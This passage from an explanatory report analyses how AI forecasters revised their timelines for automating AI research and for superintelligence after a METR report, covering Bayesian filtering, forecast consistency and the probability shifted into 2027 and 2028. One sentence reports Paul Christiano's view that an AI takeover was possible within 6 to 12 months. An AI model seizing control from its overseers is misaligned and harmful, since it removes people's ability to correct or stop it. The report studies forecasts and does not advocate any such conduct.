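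The forecasters weighed all the methods rather than simply adopting February 2027. They settled on SAR at some point in 2027 and a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that the calculations might contain errors, though probably none that would change the main conclusions.

### Filtering when the model was surprised

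Filtering is correct if the simulated histories include the true one and the measurement is accurate. Both conditions become doubtful when the evidence is extremely unlikely under the model.

A result that was very unlikely under the model is evidence against the model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a forecaster gave a 90% chance that the model was roughly right and a 10% chance that it was missing something important. The observed speed-up had a 4% chance if the model was roughly right and a 30% chance if it was missing something. The weights become 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 and 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.030, so the chance that the model is missing something rises from 10% to 45%. The filtered histories apply only if the model is roughly right, which now has a 55% chance. If they give an 85% chance of SAR within a year and the alternative gives 30%, the combined forecast is 60%.

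The alternative's predictions depend on where the model is wrong. For example, automation may help earlier than the model assumed but also level off earlier, in which case a large speed-up today would be weaker evidence about SAR. The group looked for the error in both the model's parameters and its structure but reached no firm conclusion.

We can test the filter by checking other features of the histories it keeps. Those histories reached a 1.7-fold speed-up by being unusual in several ways at once, including high research taste, with AI matching a median researcher. Outside evidence that AI has this much taste is mixed. Claude Opus 5 did well on tests of research taste, but METR found that AI still can't make major contributions on its own to the core of model training. If AI's taste is lower than the filter implies, the speed-up has come from somewhere else, such as coding, and February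 2027 is too early.

Measurement error has an effect in the same direction. The model contains many more histories with a speed-up of 1.2 than with one of 1.7, so a noisy reading of 1.7 is more likely to come from a true value below 1.7 than from one above it. METR's range was wide. Tadepalli calculates a much smaller effect, with overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast, from a survey in which the median OpenAI researcher would rather have given up 40% of the team's staff than go back to GPT-5.2. That probably understates AI's total contribution, since GPT-5.2 was itself useful, but it shows how much the answer depends on how the speed-up is measured.

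The simpler extrapolations protect the conclusion against some of these errors because they don't rely on an unlikely case in the full model, and they still put SAR between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They offer less protection if the measurement is wrong, because several of them use the same company's data. The evidence therefore supports a date within the next two years much better than it supports February 2027.

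### Other forecasters' revisions

Before METR's report, Ryan Greenblatt had raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%, as he explained in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* in spring 2026. Spread over the remaining 2.8 years, this raises the hazard from about 6% a year to about 11%.

Claude Opus 4.6 did better than he expected, as Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had before it, which made luck a less likely explanation than it would have been for a single model. He also had AI work on large software projects whose results were easy to check, and it completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work. On programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, he estimated that AI's time horizon was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. He had expected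 it to be four times as long.

Greenblatt had expected progress to be slower in 2026 than in 2025, but now expected it to be considerably faster. However, he found that AI's judgement was poor and improving much more slowly than its other skills, and most AI research isn't easy to check. He called his figures "reflectively unstable", meaning he might well give different ones after thinking longer.

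Ajeya Cotra raised her forecast on a narrower question, AI's time horizon on software tasks, within two months. On 14 January 2026, she predicted that the longest time horizon at 50% reliability would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. On 5 March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had already measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, but the model had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. She now expected more than 100 hours by December. A bell curve fitted to her January forecast on a logarithmic scale gives that outcome only about a 1% chance, so her January range was probably much too narrow.

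Metaculus forecasters have shortened their timelines the most. In 2020, they expected general AI in about 50 years. By February 2026, their median forecast was July 2033.

METR's report prompted another round of revisions in November. Cotra called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She calculated that naively extrapolating the acceleration, if it compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year, though she didn't present this as her own forecast. Mowshowitz put the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if, without a deliberate slowdown, nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. Patel also moved to an earlier forecast, of superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months. Tadepalli agreed that AI research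 had sped up but did not think superintelligence was likely in 2027.

### Whether the revisions were predictable

A forecaster who expects to raise a probability next month should raise it now. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities that the forecaster might hold after the next piece of evidence, weighted by how likely each piece of evidence is:

P(event) = sum over possible evidence of P(evidence) × P(event given that evidence).

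The invented example satisfies this rule. The high noisy reading had a 14.9% chance of appearing and would raise the forecast from 12.1% to 32.2%. Without it, the forecast should fall to 8.6%. The weighted average is 0.149 × 32.2% + 0.851 × 8.6% = 12.1%, which equals the original forecast. Such a forecast usually falls a little and occasionally jumps, so one large jump doesn't show that the earlier forecast was badly made.

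The April 2026 update applied the same reasoning to the opinions of researchers at AI companies. If none of them had expected AC by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some did must be at least weak evidence for it.

The rule also limits how often a probability can rise. When a forecast rises from 15% to 30%, the event should follow in 30% of such cases. A 15% forecast can therefore reach 30% at most half the time, or the event would happen more than 15% of the time. A single doubling like Greenblatt's is unremarkable, but the same forecaster's probabilities shouldn't keep doubling.

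The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as TED-AI before 2029, and not to the median date. With a constant hazard of 10% a year, the median is always about seven years away, so it moves later every year without any mistake by the forecaster. A median that keeps moving later is therefore weak evidence of bias, while one that keeps moving earlier is stronger evidence, because the passing of time alone would push it later.

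The AI Futures Project's medians moved later until December 2025 and then moved earlier three times. If each direction were equally likely, three moves in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time, so the pattern is only weak evidence of predictable drift. Better evidence comes from Kokotajlo, who wrote in December 2025 that he had private information suggesting shorter timelines and expected his next update to go that way. He also leaned towards later dates out of caution. The published forecast was therefore later than he believed, and it moved earlier in April, as he had expected. Part of that move was predictable, although the new time horizons and Opus 4.6 probably explain most of it.

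Mowshowitz makes the broader charge that many people in November were making updates they should have made earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing faster internal progress for months, and he asks what people had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to find. The charge has some merit, since in August Kokotajlo had assumed only half the coding uplift that Anthropic's staff reported. But he had reasons to discount their reports, including METR's much lower measurements, and an outside assessment deserved more weight than a company's account of itself.

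Greenblatt has reported evidence in both directions. In the earlier *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that he had seen good arguments that time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but that progress turned out to be only about 50% faster than the historical rate. Cotra's errors look more systematic. Her 2020 forecast was also too slow, and she acknowledges the pattern with the "again" in her title. Metaculus's median fell by several decades, which suggests that its forecasters also reacted too slowly, unless a few large advances simply surprised them.

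Nearly all the 2026 revisions went in the same direction, but they aren't independent, because the forecasters were reacting to the same models and the same report. Tadepalli considers the reactions "suspiciously asymmetric". He points to Google DeepMind, which caught up on public benchmarks although its research automation looks closer to OpenAI's than to what METR described at Anthropic. If a widening Anthropic lead would have been evidence that AI-driven research was taking off, DeepMind's catching up must be some evidence against it.

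### How much probability moved into 2027 and 2028

The August percentiles show how large the November revision was. The table uses linear interpolation between each forecaster's 10%, 50% and 90% dates for AC.

| Forecaster | August: AC by end of 2027 | August: AC by end of 2028 | November: SAR by end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 52% | 69% | Over 50% |
| Halstead | 29% | 49% | Over 50% |
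| Lifland | 18% | 34% | Over 50% |

A SAR also has to pass the test for an AC, so in August no forecaster could have given SAR a higher probability than AC. Lifland's chance of SAR by the end of 2027 therefore rose from at most about 18% to more than 50%, which moved at least 32 percentage points from later years to 2027 or earlier. Kokotajlo's forecast changed less, because he had already given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. His median moved about a year earlier.

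Evidence that raises the probability for 2027 can also raise it for 2028. In the invented example, the noisy reading raised the probability for each of the first three years, and most of the offsetting loss came from dates more than ten years away. A nearly exact reading would remove almost all the probability from the years after the first two. METR's range of uncertainty is wide, so the noisy case is the better guide, and 2028 should remain a fairly likely year for SAR if 2027 passes without it.

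The late tail had been shrinking slowly before November. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Lifland's 90% date for AC moved from 2085 to October 2070, while his median moved only about two and a half years. He still gave a 10% chance that AC would take more than 44 years. If the November evidence reduced the total probability after 2027 from 82% to less than 50%, and scaled every later date down equally, that 10% would fall to about 6% or less. Filtering lowers it further, because the slowest histories are the least likely to produce a 1.7-fold speed-up. Allowing for a faulty measurement raises it somewhat.

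The curve also narrows as it moves earlier, because the possible arrival dates are closer together when progress is fast than when it is slow. The AI Futures Project had expected this narrowing at the beginning of 2026.

The tail should shrink less for superintelligence than for SAR. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. Tadepalli argues that the report has no bearing on the step from SAR to TED-AI, which may depend on collecting data in fields outside AI research. Suppose a forecaster in August gave a 20% chance that such an obstacle would hold up progress for many years after SAR. If METR's results were equally likely with or without the obstacle, the forecaster should still give a 20% chance that superintelligence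 comes many years after SAR, even if SAR is certain to arrive in 2027.
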